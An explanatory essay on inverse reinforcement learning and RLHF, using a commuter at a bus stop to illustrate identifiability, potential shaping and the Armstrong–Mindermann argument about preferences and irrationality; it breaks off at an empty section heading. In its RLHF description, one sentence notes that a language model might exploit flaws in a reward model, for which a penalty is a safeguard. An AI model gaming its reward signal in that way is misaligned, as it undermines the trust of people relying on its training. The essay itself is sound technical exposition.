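# Inferring Human Preferences from Behaviour: Identifiability, Misrepresentation and Miscommunication

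## Inferring what people want from what they do

Preference inference tries to work out what a person wants from how she behaves. The evidence may be the route she drives, the goods she buys, when she switches a machine off, or which of two texts she says is better. Economists have drawn such inferences for decades. Computer scientists took up the problem around 2000, when they wanted machines to pursue goals that nobody had managed to write down. They describe what an agent wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, fits a reward model to people's comparisons of an AI system's outputs, then uses that model to train the system.

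### Why not ask, or copy?

Most people cannot supply their reward function when an engineer asks for it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and computational literature, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The task is familiar to everyone, but it is unclear how to reward the robot numerically for doing it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the same point about driving. A good driver constantly balances speed against safety and comfort. She would struggle to write down the rate at which she trades one for another, but she can demonstrate it by driving.

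The other shortcut is imitation learning, which fits a rule that reproduces a person's recorded actions without assuming anything about her goals. This can be enough when future circumstances resemble the recorded ones, but it breaks down when they change. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The controller trained by imitation failed completely, while an agent using the inferred reward function developed a new, crawling gait.

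Economists face the same difficulty when they predict the effects of new policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence about a lower one. A model that only copied existing behaviour could not predict how people would respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how they would respond to other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions.

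How accurate the inferred preferences must be depends on their use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who only wants a better imitator need not care whether the inferred reward function matches the person's real aims, as long as it improves the imitation. The match is essential when the goal is to learn what the person wants, as it is for an AI system meant to serve people.

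### The vocabulary, at a bus stop

Suppose a commuter, Ana, stands at a bus stop after work. Every five minutes she either waits or sets off on foot. The standard framework for such repeated decisions, the Markov decision process, has these parts:

- A *state* is a situation: at the stop, on the bus, at home.
- An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. At the stop, Ana can wait or walk.
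- The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state. If Ana waits, the bus comes within five minutes with probability one half; otherwise she is still at the stop. If she walks, she gets home.
- The *reward function* gives −1 for five minutes of waiting, −2 for the bus ride, −4 for the walk and 0 for being at home.
- The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards the later they come. Here it is 0.8 per step, which is steep but keeps the sums easy.

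A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it. If Ana always waits, her value $V$ at the stop satisfies

$$V = -1 + 0.8\left(\tfrac12 \times (-2) + \tfrac12 \times V\right),$$

which gives $V = -3$. Walking at once is worth −4, so waiting is the best policy. *Regret* is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one for the true reward function, and a commuter with Ana's rewards who always walks has a regret of 1.

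If the drivers go on strike, the transition function changes but the rewards don't. Waiting forever is now worth −5, and walking is still worth −4. A machine that had copied Ana's habit would stay at the stop, while one that had learned her reward function would recompute and walk. But many other reward functions fit the same habit, and a machine that had learned one of those might not walk.

### Three models of how people choose

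To infer Ana's wishes from her behaviour, an observer needs an assumption about how her wishes produce it. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model, which they define as a function from reward functions (what a person wants) to policies (what she does). IRL works backwards from the policy to the reward function. Three behavioural models dominate the field.

Under the *optimal* model, the person always takes a best action. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which introduced the formal problem, assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal in this sense. If Ana's rewards are as above, the model gives probability zero to her walking, so an observer who saw her walk on even one evening would have to rule out her true rewards.

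*Boltzmann rationality* allows for error. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For Ana, $Q^*$ is −3 for waiting and −4 for walking. With $\beta = 1$ she waits with probability

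$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3} + e^{-4}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73.$$

With $\beta = 3$ the figure is 0.95, and with $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random. Her lapses lower the value of her policy, which at $\beta = 1$ is about −3.38, a regret of 0.38. A machine that copied her would have the same regret, while one that inferred her rewards correctly could wait every time and so do better than the person it learned from.

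*Maximum causal entropy* builds the randomness into the goal by assuming that the person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for the entropy (unpredictability) of her own behaviour. The formula has the same exponential shape, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, but the value of each action now includes future bonuses. With $\alpha = 1$, Ana waits about 76 per cent of the time instead of 73, because waiting often leads back to the stop, where she has another open choice. Skalse and Abate suggest that the bonus roughly captures caution, since people with limited attention tend to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. This is a more sensible reading than the literal one, in which commuters want to be unpredictable.

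All three models are crude, and Skalse and Abate cite evidence that data from real people differ visibly from data simulated under these standard assumptions. The models are appealing because they turn a vague question into one with a computable answer.

### The older version in economics

Economists call inferring preferences from choices "revealed preference". If a shopper takes tea when she could have had coffee at the same price, they infer that she prefers tea. Daniel McFadden's work on random utility in the 1970s turned this idea into a statistical method, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to decisions made over time.

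Economists explain erratic choice differently from how computer scientists usually do. In the economists' model, a person always takes her best option, but the observer doesn't see everything that affects her choice. Ana may walk because the evening is warm or because a friend is going the same way. If these hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by maximum causal entropy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves this equivalence and concludes that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two explanations. The same choice frequencies could therefore come from a person who randomises or from one who has a good reason every time, which shows how hard it is to tell preferences from irrationality by watching.

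### Fitting a reward function to behaviour

A widely used IRL procedure, due to Brian Ziebart and colleagues, starts from a record of what the person did in each state. The observer describes rewards as a weighted sum of features, such as minutes spent waiting and minutes spent walking, and guesses the weights. He computes the policy that the behavioural model predicts from those weights, then compares the expected total of each feature under that policy with the person's actual total. If the person walked more than predicted, he raises the weight on walking. He repeats these steps until the totals agree. Rawat and Rust show that this matching gives the same answer as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. They report that Ziebart's group applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly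 80 per cent of the routes in data that the group had held back. The largest published application they know of, at Google Maps, used 110 million trips and a reward function with 360 million parameters.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that many kinds of feedback, not only demonstrations, are choices from a set of options. On this view, an observer can apply the Boltzmann formula to each choice, replacing $Q^*$ with the reward of a whole course of events. For example, someone who demonstrates a task chooses one course of events from all those she could have shown, and someone who hits the off switch chooses to have the robot stop rather than carry on. The observer often has to guess the set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

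A comparison has the advantage that the options are on the table. Two are on offer, $A$ and $B$, and with $\beta$ set to 1 the Boltzmann formula shrinks to

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $A$'s reward is 2 points higher than $B$'s, the model predicts that people will prefer $A$ about 88 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, compare it to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and fitted a reward function to the answers. They counted "equally good" as an even split and left out pairs that people felt unable to compare.

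RLHF applies the same model to text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, describe three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on answers that people have written, which is plain imitation.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the results. In one of the survey's examples the question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is Jacob Zuma; the other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a current source. The annotator preferred the second, and the fitting procedure adjusts the reward model so that such verdicts become as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.
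3. An algorithm changes the language model so that its answers earn more predicted reward. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage, since it might otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

The second stage is useful in practice, according to Liu and colleagues, because judging two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. A person can therefore guide a system towards answers that she could not have produced herself. But comparisons provide less information. The formula uses only the difference $r(A) - r(B)$, so adding 10 points to every answer's score would leave all the predictions unchanged.

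### Too little data, or the wrong kind

An inference about preferences can fall short for two reasons. One is *estimation* error, which comes from a limited sample. Suppose an observer knows that Ana has $\beta = 1$ and records 25 of her decisions at the stop. Even if she waits 73 per cent of the time, the usual margin of error runs from about 55 to 91 per cent, so the gap in value between waiting and walking could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.3. Observing her on more evenings solves this problem. After 2,500 decisions, the range narrows to between 0.9 and 1.1.

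*Identification* concerns what would remain uncertain with endless data. A reward function is identifiable if such data fix it uniquely, and partially identifiable if they only narrow it to a set. Suppose the observer does not know $\beta$. A second commuter has rewards half the size of Ana's but chooses with $\beta = 2$. She also waits 73 per cent of the time, so no amount of data on their choices would distinguish the two women. Kang points out that when two reward functions produce the same policy, no estimator can tell them apart from behaviour alone, because the data look the same under both. A better algorithm or more data of the same kind would therefore not help.

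Such ambiguity is sometimes harmless. A machine that waits for the bus serves both commuters best, and Skalse and Abate stress that an application needs only the information about the reward function that affects its decisions. The ambiguity becomes serious when reward functions that fit the recorded behaviour lead to different decisions, as they may when a system compares the interests of two people or enters a situation that the record does not cover.

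How much we can learn about a person's preferences from their behaviour is therefore a question even when everyone acts in good faith. A separate question is what happens when the information a person gives is misleading. Ana might tell a travel app that she cannot bear walking because she hopes for a subsidised taxi, or she might tick the wrong box on a badly designed form. In both cases, the app records the same false preference.

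## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many reward functions

An observer cannot pin down a person's reward function even if his behavioural model is correct and he knows her whole policy, meaning how often she would take each action in every situation her environment can produce. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's cost function by watching it act optimally.

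The reward functions that fit the observed behaviour make up the *feasible set*. Under the optimal model, whatever the person does in a state must be worth at least as much to her as anything else she could do there, so each of her habits adds a condition that every reward function in the set must meet. When Ana waits for her bus, the observer learns that waiting is worth at least as much to her as walking, but not how much worse, if at all, walking would be. Ng and Russell wrote these conditions as linear inequalities in 2000, and each new observation can rule out more reward functions.

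### Indifference and units

Under the optimal model, the feasible set always contains a reward function that gives the same number everywhere, because anything a person does is optimal if she is indifferent between all outcomes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an algorithm which always recognised such a person would have to misjudge others, since she might behave exactly like someone with strong preferences and the algorithm would have to give the same answer for both. They therefore require an algorithm to be right only about people who want something. Boltzmann rationality removes this particular problem because an indifferent person would then choose at random, which Ana does not do.

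Changing the units makes no difference to optimal behaviour either. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount in every state, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states describe the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which result from subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. Amin and Singh class constant rewards and changes of units together as *representational unidentifiability* and regard it as largely superficial. That seems right unless a system has to compare the interests of two people.

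Amin and Singh contrast this with *experimental unidentifiability*, which arises when the observed behaviour fits two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. In their maze example, an agent takes a shortest path to a square x from any starting point. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little less and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. The observer cannot tell which is true from the original maze, but can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent settles at y instead of x if reaching x would take at least 11 steps and reaching y at most 4, so the observer can infer roughly how the two rewards compare.

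### Potential shaping

A person's rewards can also move through time without affecting what she does. Let $\Phi$, called a potential, assign any number to each state, and let $s'$ be the state that follows $s$. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward function $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

On entering a state the person receives an advance, and at the next step she pays it back. Over a whole course of events the advances and repayments cancel, except for one term:

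$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

That term depends on where she starts, not on what she does. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given starting point, so the best policy stays the best. Skalse and Abate credit Ng and colleagues with proving in 1999 that this holds for every transition function. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same in every state.

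Take a person in state A with a discount factor of 0.9. She can stay, which pays 0, or go to state B, which pays 1. Once in B she remains there for good, at 0 per step. Now set $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 5$:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Go from A to B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 5.5 |
| Remain in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |

The shaped rewards describe someone who is thrilled to arrive in B and mildly bored there ever after. Going is worth

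$$5.5 + 0.9 \times \frac{-0.5}{1-0.9} = 5.5 - 4.5 = 1,$$

exactly as before. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour, and this includes the lapses of a Boltzmann-rational person, because each action has the same value under both. A machine that learned the shaped rewards and used them in this environment would serve her perfectly.

Now change the environment. B ends after one step, and A offers a further option worth 3. By her true rewards, the person should take the 3, since going to B is still worth only 1. The machine needs a reward for the step out of B, which it has never seen anyone take. If it carries over the −0.5 that a step in B has always brought, it values going at

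$$5.5 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = 5.05.$$

It therefore sends her to B, and she loses 2.

Shaping alone would not have caused this mistake. With the potential set to 0 after the end, a consistently shaped reward for leaving B would be 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, and going would again be worth 5.5 − 4.5 = 1. But the machine could not learn the −5 from her behaviour, because nobody could leave B in the first environment and so any reward for leaving would have fitted.

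### The bus strike again

Skalse and Abate call this second kind of freedom *S′-redistribution*. An observer can change the rewards attached to the possible results of an action, as long as the expected reward of each action in each state stays the same. Results with probability zero can have any reward. When an action has several possible results, a higher reward for one can offset a lower reward for another.

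Ana gets a reward of −1 for every five minutes she waits, whether or not the bus comes. A second commuter gets 1 if no bus comes and −3 if one does. On a normal evening the two outcomes are equally likely, so her average reward is also −1 and she behaves just like Ana. During a strike, Ana walks home, but the second commuter stays at the stop, because waiting forever is now worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to her. A machine that inferred the second commuter's reward function from Ana's behaviour on normal evenings would keep Ana waiting during the strike.

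We have a good reason to reject the second reward function, because hardly anyone enjoys waiting for a bus and hates to see it come. But that reason comes from what we know about commuters in general, not from Ana's policy.

A strike is a drastic change, but Skalse and Abate prove that even the slightest change in the transition function can be enough. They measure the distance between two reward functions in a given environment on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when the two rank all policies in the same order, and a small distance guarantees a small regret. However little the environment changes, some pairs of reward functions that fitted the old behaviour have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment.

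At the bus stop, the rewards for the two results of waiting can be enormous as long as they average −1. For example, the reward could be 1,000 when no bus comes and −1,002 when one does. If the chance of a bus rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the expected reward for waiting falls from −1 to about −21. A machine with this reward function would then send Ana home on foot because a bus had become more likely.

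A change in patience can have the same effect. In the example of A and B, the boredom balances the thrill only at a discount factor of 0.9. If the machine used the shaped rewards with a factor of 0.92, going would be worth −0.25, so it would advise the person to stay in A, even though going is still worth 1 by her true rewards.

These worst cases rule out a guarantee that rewards learned in one environment will work in another, but they don't show that such rewards usually fail. A learned reward did transfer, for example, to the simulated robot that learned to crawl after losing two legs. When transfer works, the method must have used something other than the recorded behaviour to pick a suitable reward from the feasible set.

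### Why lapses are informative

How much ambiguity remains depends on the behavioural model. For Boltzmann rationality with a known $\beta$, and for maximum causal entropy with a known $\alpha$, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The scale of the rewards is no longer ambiguous, because doubling them would make the person choose more decisively. Neither transformation changes how policies rank in the original environment, so the observer can work out the person's full ranking of policies there.

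Under the optimal model, far more reward functions fit the same behaviour. An observer can assign any value to each state, then choose rewards so that the person's usual actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short by any amount. Ana's walk home could be worth −4 or −400. If someone always drinks tea, a waiter can't tell from that whether to bring her coffee or water when the tea runs out. Skalse and Abate show that, unless the environment has only one state and two actions, some reward functions share all their best policies but rank the rest differently. The observer can identify even the best policies only if the person sometimes takes every action that is tied for best. If she always breaks ties the same way, the observer can't distinguish a tied option from a worse one.

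A fallible person's preferences are easier to infer than those of someone who always chooses the best option. How often the fallible person picks an inferior option shows how much worse she considers it, provided that her mistakes follow the assumed formula.

### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues count exactly how much information is missing under maximum causal entropy. With 10 states and 3 actions, the observer has 30 rewards to find. The policy gives him 3 probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so he has only 20 independent facts and is short by 10, one per state. Their first theorem shows what the missing numbers are. The observer can assign any value $v(s)$ to each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy $\pi$:

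$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $P$ is the transition function. A person may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and the formula shows why an observer cannot separate these two motives from behaviour in a single environment.

Economists face the same problem in models of dynamic choice. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that economists can identify a person's utilities in such a model only if they first assume her discount factor, the distribution of the hidden influences on her choices and the utility of one reference option. For instance, they might set the utility of not buying a car to zero in every state. This supplies one number per state, which is exactly how many are missing by Cao and colleagues' count. If the assumption is wrong, however, it could distort predictions about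 a new tax.

A second environment can supply evidence instead. At a discount factor of 0.92, someone with the true rewards in the earlier example still goes to B, while someone with the shaped rewards stays in A. The same differences that make a move to a new environment risky therefore also allow an observer to discover which rewards are the true ones. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies based on the same rewards are enough to identify those rewards up to a constant, if the discount factors or transition functions differ sufficiently. The exact requirement is a condition on a system of linear equations, which usually holds when the person's actions have varied effects on what happens next.

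This is hard in practice because the observer may have to find two people who want the same things but differ in patience, and he has to know how patient each of them is. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the rewards. They also assume that a reward depends only on the state and the action. A second discount factor would therefore not distinguish Ana from the commuter who hates to see the bus, because waiting has the same expected reward for both. The observer needs a different timetable to tell them apart.

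Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can change the agent's environment at will. They assume an optimal agent whose rewards depend only on the state it is in, which removes potential shaping as a source of ambiguity. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to remain in. Each round eliminates half the candidates for the best state, and a similar contest finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and accepting a gamble between the best state and the worst. By adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, the experimenter finds where each state lies between the two extremes. He can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states, about 20 experiments would find the two extremes and another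 10 would place the rest to within a thousandth of the full range.

Amin and Singh concede that no real experimenter has such power. People also care about many things they will never be able to affect, and their choices cannot show how much they care.

### Learning from surprises

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), starts from a more natural situation, in which a machine helps the same person with a series of tasks. Each task has its own known goal, such as parking a car. The person also has preferences that apply to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The machine has to learn these preferences, because otherwise it might park neatly but box in the car next to it.

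If the machine can choose the tasks, it can attach known bonuses to particular states and see which ones change the person's behaviour. It can find her rewards to within $\varepsilon$ by halving the range of possible bonuses each time, which takes a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Because the sizes of the bonuses are known, they also fix the scale of her rewards, leaving only an added constant unidentified.

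Circumstances usually determine the tasks, and then the machine may never identify the rewards. If the person only ever parks in the same empty street, the machine will learn nothing about her courtesy, but it will also make no mistakes there, because it can repeat what she showed it the first time. Amin and colleagues give a method that limits the machine's mistakes across a sequence of tasks. The machine encloses all the reward functions it still considers possible in an ellipsoid and acts on the one at the centre. If the result falls short of the person's best policy by more than $\varepsilon$, it counts as a mistake, and she demonstrates what she would have done. Her demonstration rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the machine draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With rewards that depend on 10 features, each demonstration reduces the ellipsoid's volume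 by at least 4 per cent. For $d$ features, the machine makes at most of the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, whatever the sequence of tasks.

This guarantee is more useful than identification when someone supervises the machine closely. It limits how often the machine will err, but not how badly. A mistake about how to park does little harm, but one about a medical treatment might be irreversible.

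### Choosing from what is left

When no more evidence is available, a method has to pick one reward function from the feasible set. Ng and Russell proposed taking the one under which the person's actions beat the next-best alternatives by the widest total margin, with a penalty that favours small rewards and leaves most states with zero reward. This choice is meant to give the strongest and simplest explanation of the person's behaviour. Amin and Singh call all such rules heuristics and note that a second experiment can refute the reward function a rule selects.

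They tested the rule on 100 random simulated mazes with ten penalty strengths. In each 100-square maze, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best combination of a single maze and penalty strength misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average. Amin and Singh try to shrink the feasible set instead of refining the choice within it. Their algorithm picks each new maze to remove as much of the set as possible, however the agent responds. They prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as much.

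Skalse and Abate represent all the reward functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution with the one that has the smallest values. Researchers can then check whether two algorithms have found the same answer in different forms. Being chosen as the representative does not make a reward function more likely to be the person's own.

### Alice and Bob

Even an observer who knows a person's reward function may not know enough to help her. In an example from an online discussion among alignment researchers, Alice and Bob are both perfectly rational, but Alice isn't sure what she ultimately values. Suppose she thinks it 60 per cent likely that only human welfare matters and 40 per cent likely that only animal welfare does, and acts on the weighted average. Bob is sure that he values both, in the same proportions. They give the same sums to the same charities. But if a helper discovered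 which view Alice would reach after learning more, it should redirect all her donations to one cause and leave Bob's as they are.

One participant objected that Alice would look for information about her own values and Bob wouldn't. The example was meant to exclude this by supposing that Alice had no way of learning more. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the observer has other evidence, such as what Alice does when she learns anything about morality. A sufficiently capable observer could learn something even from watching her eat breakfast, since it would tell him about her brain and so help him predict how she would respond to a moral argument. An AI uncertain about her response would also tend to create situations in which she learned more. Christiano thought one would have to restrict such a system severely before the problem arose. The example's author did not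 claim that he was wrong, but pointed out that the problem would arise if there were even one aspect of Alice's values that nobody could help her understand.

Christiano's reply makes this a case of experimental unidentifiability, because Alice and Bob have different policies once we include situations in which Alice has heard a convincing argument. The observer can wait for such a situation, bring it about, or predict what she would do in it from what he knows of her mind. But if Alice changes her donations after hearing an argument, she may have discovered what she values, or a clever speaker may only have swayed her. To tell which, the observer needs to know how her wishes produce her behaviour, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued he cannot learn from her behaviour alone.

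## Why preferences and irrationality cannot be separated by observation alone

An observer rarely knows how a person turns her preferences into actions, so he has to infer both. If Ana walks home instead of taking the bus, she may enjoy walking, or she may prefer the bus but have misread the timetable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer can't tell which is true from her behaviour alone, however much of it he sees, and that choosing the simplest explanation (Occam's razor) doesn't solve the problem.

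### Any wish fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function, with values between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all her reasoning, including her biases and errors. A behavioural model has the same form as the planner, but it is the observer's assumption about how she reasons, which may differ from how she actually does. A pair is *compatible* with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, and has to find the right pair among the compatible ones.

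Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. If someone claims that Ana wants above all to get soaked in the rain, he can add that her planner makes her take the bus whatever she wants, and nothing she does will contradict him.

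Changing the environment can resolve ambiguity when the observer knows the planner, but it doesn't help when the planner is unknown. The theorem still applies because the observer could treat all the environments as one large environment.

The same problem appears in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, the observer has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

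Here $P(p)$ is the probability he assigns to each planner before seeing the behaviour. Without it, the left-hand side is undefined. Standard behavioural models avoid the problem by assigning a probability of 1 to one planner, such as Boltzmann rationality.

### How much a cautious machine could lose

The ambiguity would matter less if a machine could act so cautiously that no reward function made its choices very bad. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that it can't. They studied a machine whose information about rewards may be corrupted in unknown ways, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to a machine that knows nothing about the planner. Whatever policy $\pi$ the machine follows,

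$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi', R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Some reward function therefore gives the machine at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

A single choice shows where the half comes from. Suppose a machine must order tea or coffee for someone, and each drink may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The largest possible regret is 2, when it orders the drink worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it always orders tea, it risks this maximum. Tossing a coin reduces its worst-case expected regret to 1, half the maximum. No rule does better, because any rule that favours one drink does worse than the coin with a person who wants the other.

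This is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones nobody would take seriously, so it doesn't predict how badly a machine would usually do. In a report published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), a reviewer of an earlier draft pointed out that Everitt's group had already proved the theorem, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their argument about simplicity instead.

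### Three degenerate explanations

Most people would dismiss the idea that Ana longs to get soaked as needlessly elaborate. If simpler explanations are more likely to be true, perhaps the observer can discard such stories and keep the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann reply with three pairs that are both very simple and useless. They call them *degenerate*, and prove that each is compatible with any policy at all. Suppose Ana waits when the buses are running and walks when the drivers are on strike:

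| Planner | Reward function | Ana, on this account | What a machine serving her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | wants nothing and acts from habit | anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for any alternative | wants to do exactly what she does | keep her doing it |
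| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for any alternative | hates everything she does | make her do something else |

The third pair is the second with both parts reversed. The same reversal also works on a sensible explanation. If the signs of Ana's true rewards are reversed and she always plans for the lowest total instead of the highest, waiting on a normal evening is worth 3 and walking 4, so she waits. During a strike, waiting forever is worth 5 and walking is still worth 4, so she walks. The reversed pair predicts her behaviour perfectly, but a machine that accepted its rewards as hers would send her home on foot when the buses were running and leave her at the stop during a strike.

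### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Take any compatible pair $(p, R)$ and a program that produces it. A short addition applies $p$ to $R$ and so produces the policy $\pi$. Another turns $\pi$ into the indifferent planner $p_\pi$, which always returns $\pi$, and adds a reward function of zero. So

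$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the additions. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs need only similar additions. Every degenerate pair is therefore within $c$ of the shortest program for any compatible pair. Reversing both parts of a pair is another short operation, so a sensible pair and its reverse have nearly the same complexity. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these basic operations take little code.

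Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture this and support it with mostly qualitative arguments, because a formal definition of a sensible pair would probably solve the whole problem.

Their main argument is that a sensible account of a person contains a lot of detail about her mistakes. In one experiment, people looked at the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then influenced how much they would pay for goods. To describe this bias, called anchoring, a planner has to specify how strong it is, why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine, and who is most susceptible. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known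 puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would therefore reflect choices made by whoever did the judging, and these choices add information beyond the person's policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates goals from errors, and they have not found one.

Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her entire policy. From a sensible pair, an observer could calculate how far she falls short of her own goals in each situation. For the degenerate pairs, this calculation is trivial, because the first two imply that she never errs and the third implies that she errs at every step. A program for the sensible pair must therefore encode her mistakes in detail as well as her policy,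 unless some short procedure derives one from the other.

Critics have replied that the sensible pair could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If a brain does contain goals and an imperfect planner, the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour might work by simulating them. Each degenerate pair would then need the sensible pair to generate the policy, which would make it slightly longer. The critics compare this to a physical law that lists every event in history, with an empty universe as its initial condition. Such a law fits all the evidence, but they argue that nobody thinks it discredits Occam's razor, because the real laws and initial conditions are presumably shorter than the list.

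This is a serious objection to the conjecture because even a small difference in length can matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a pair that needs ten more bits is about a thousand times less likely. The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, so the sensible pair could still be shorter. The NIPS reviewer had also called the assumption behind the simplicity argument strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in the authors' response convincing.

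The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. It may take a few more bits to express the two reversals, but the number depends on the programming language. In a language where planners minimise by default, the reversed pair would be shorter to write than the sensible one. The observer cannot tell from Ana's behaviour which language to use.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that simplicity depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code. Occam's razor would then select the right answer, but only because the designer had built it into the language. Humans may be in a similar position, since we easily distinguish what our friends want from the mistakes they make. Perhaps our minds come equipped to do this, and so the division seems simple to us.

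Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent planner still scores well, because it runs no more slowly than the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the first pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the other two. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would still allow a mixture in which Ana is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

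### A hand of poker

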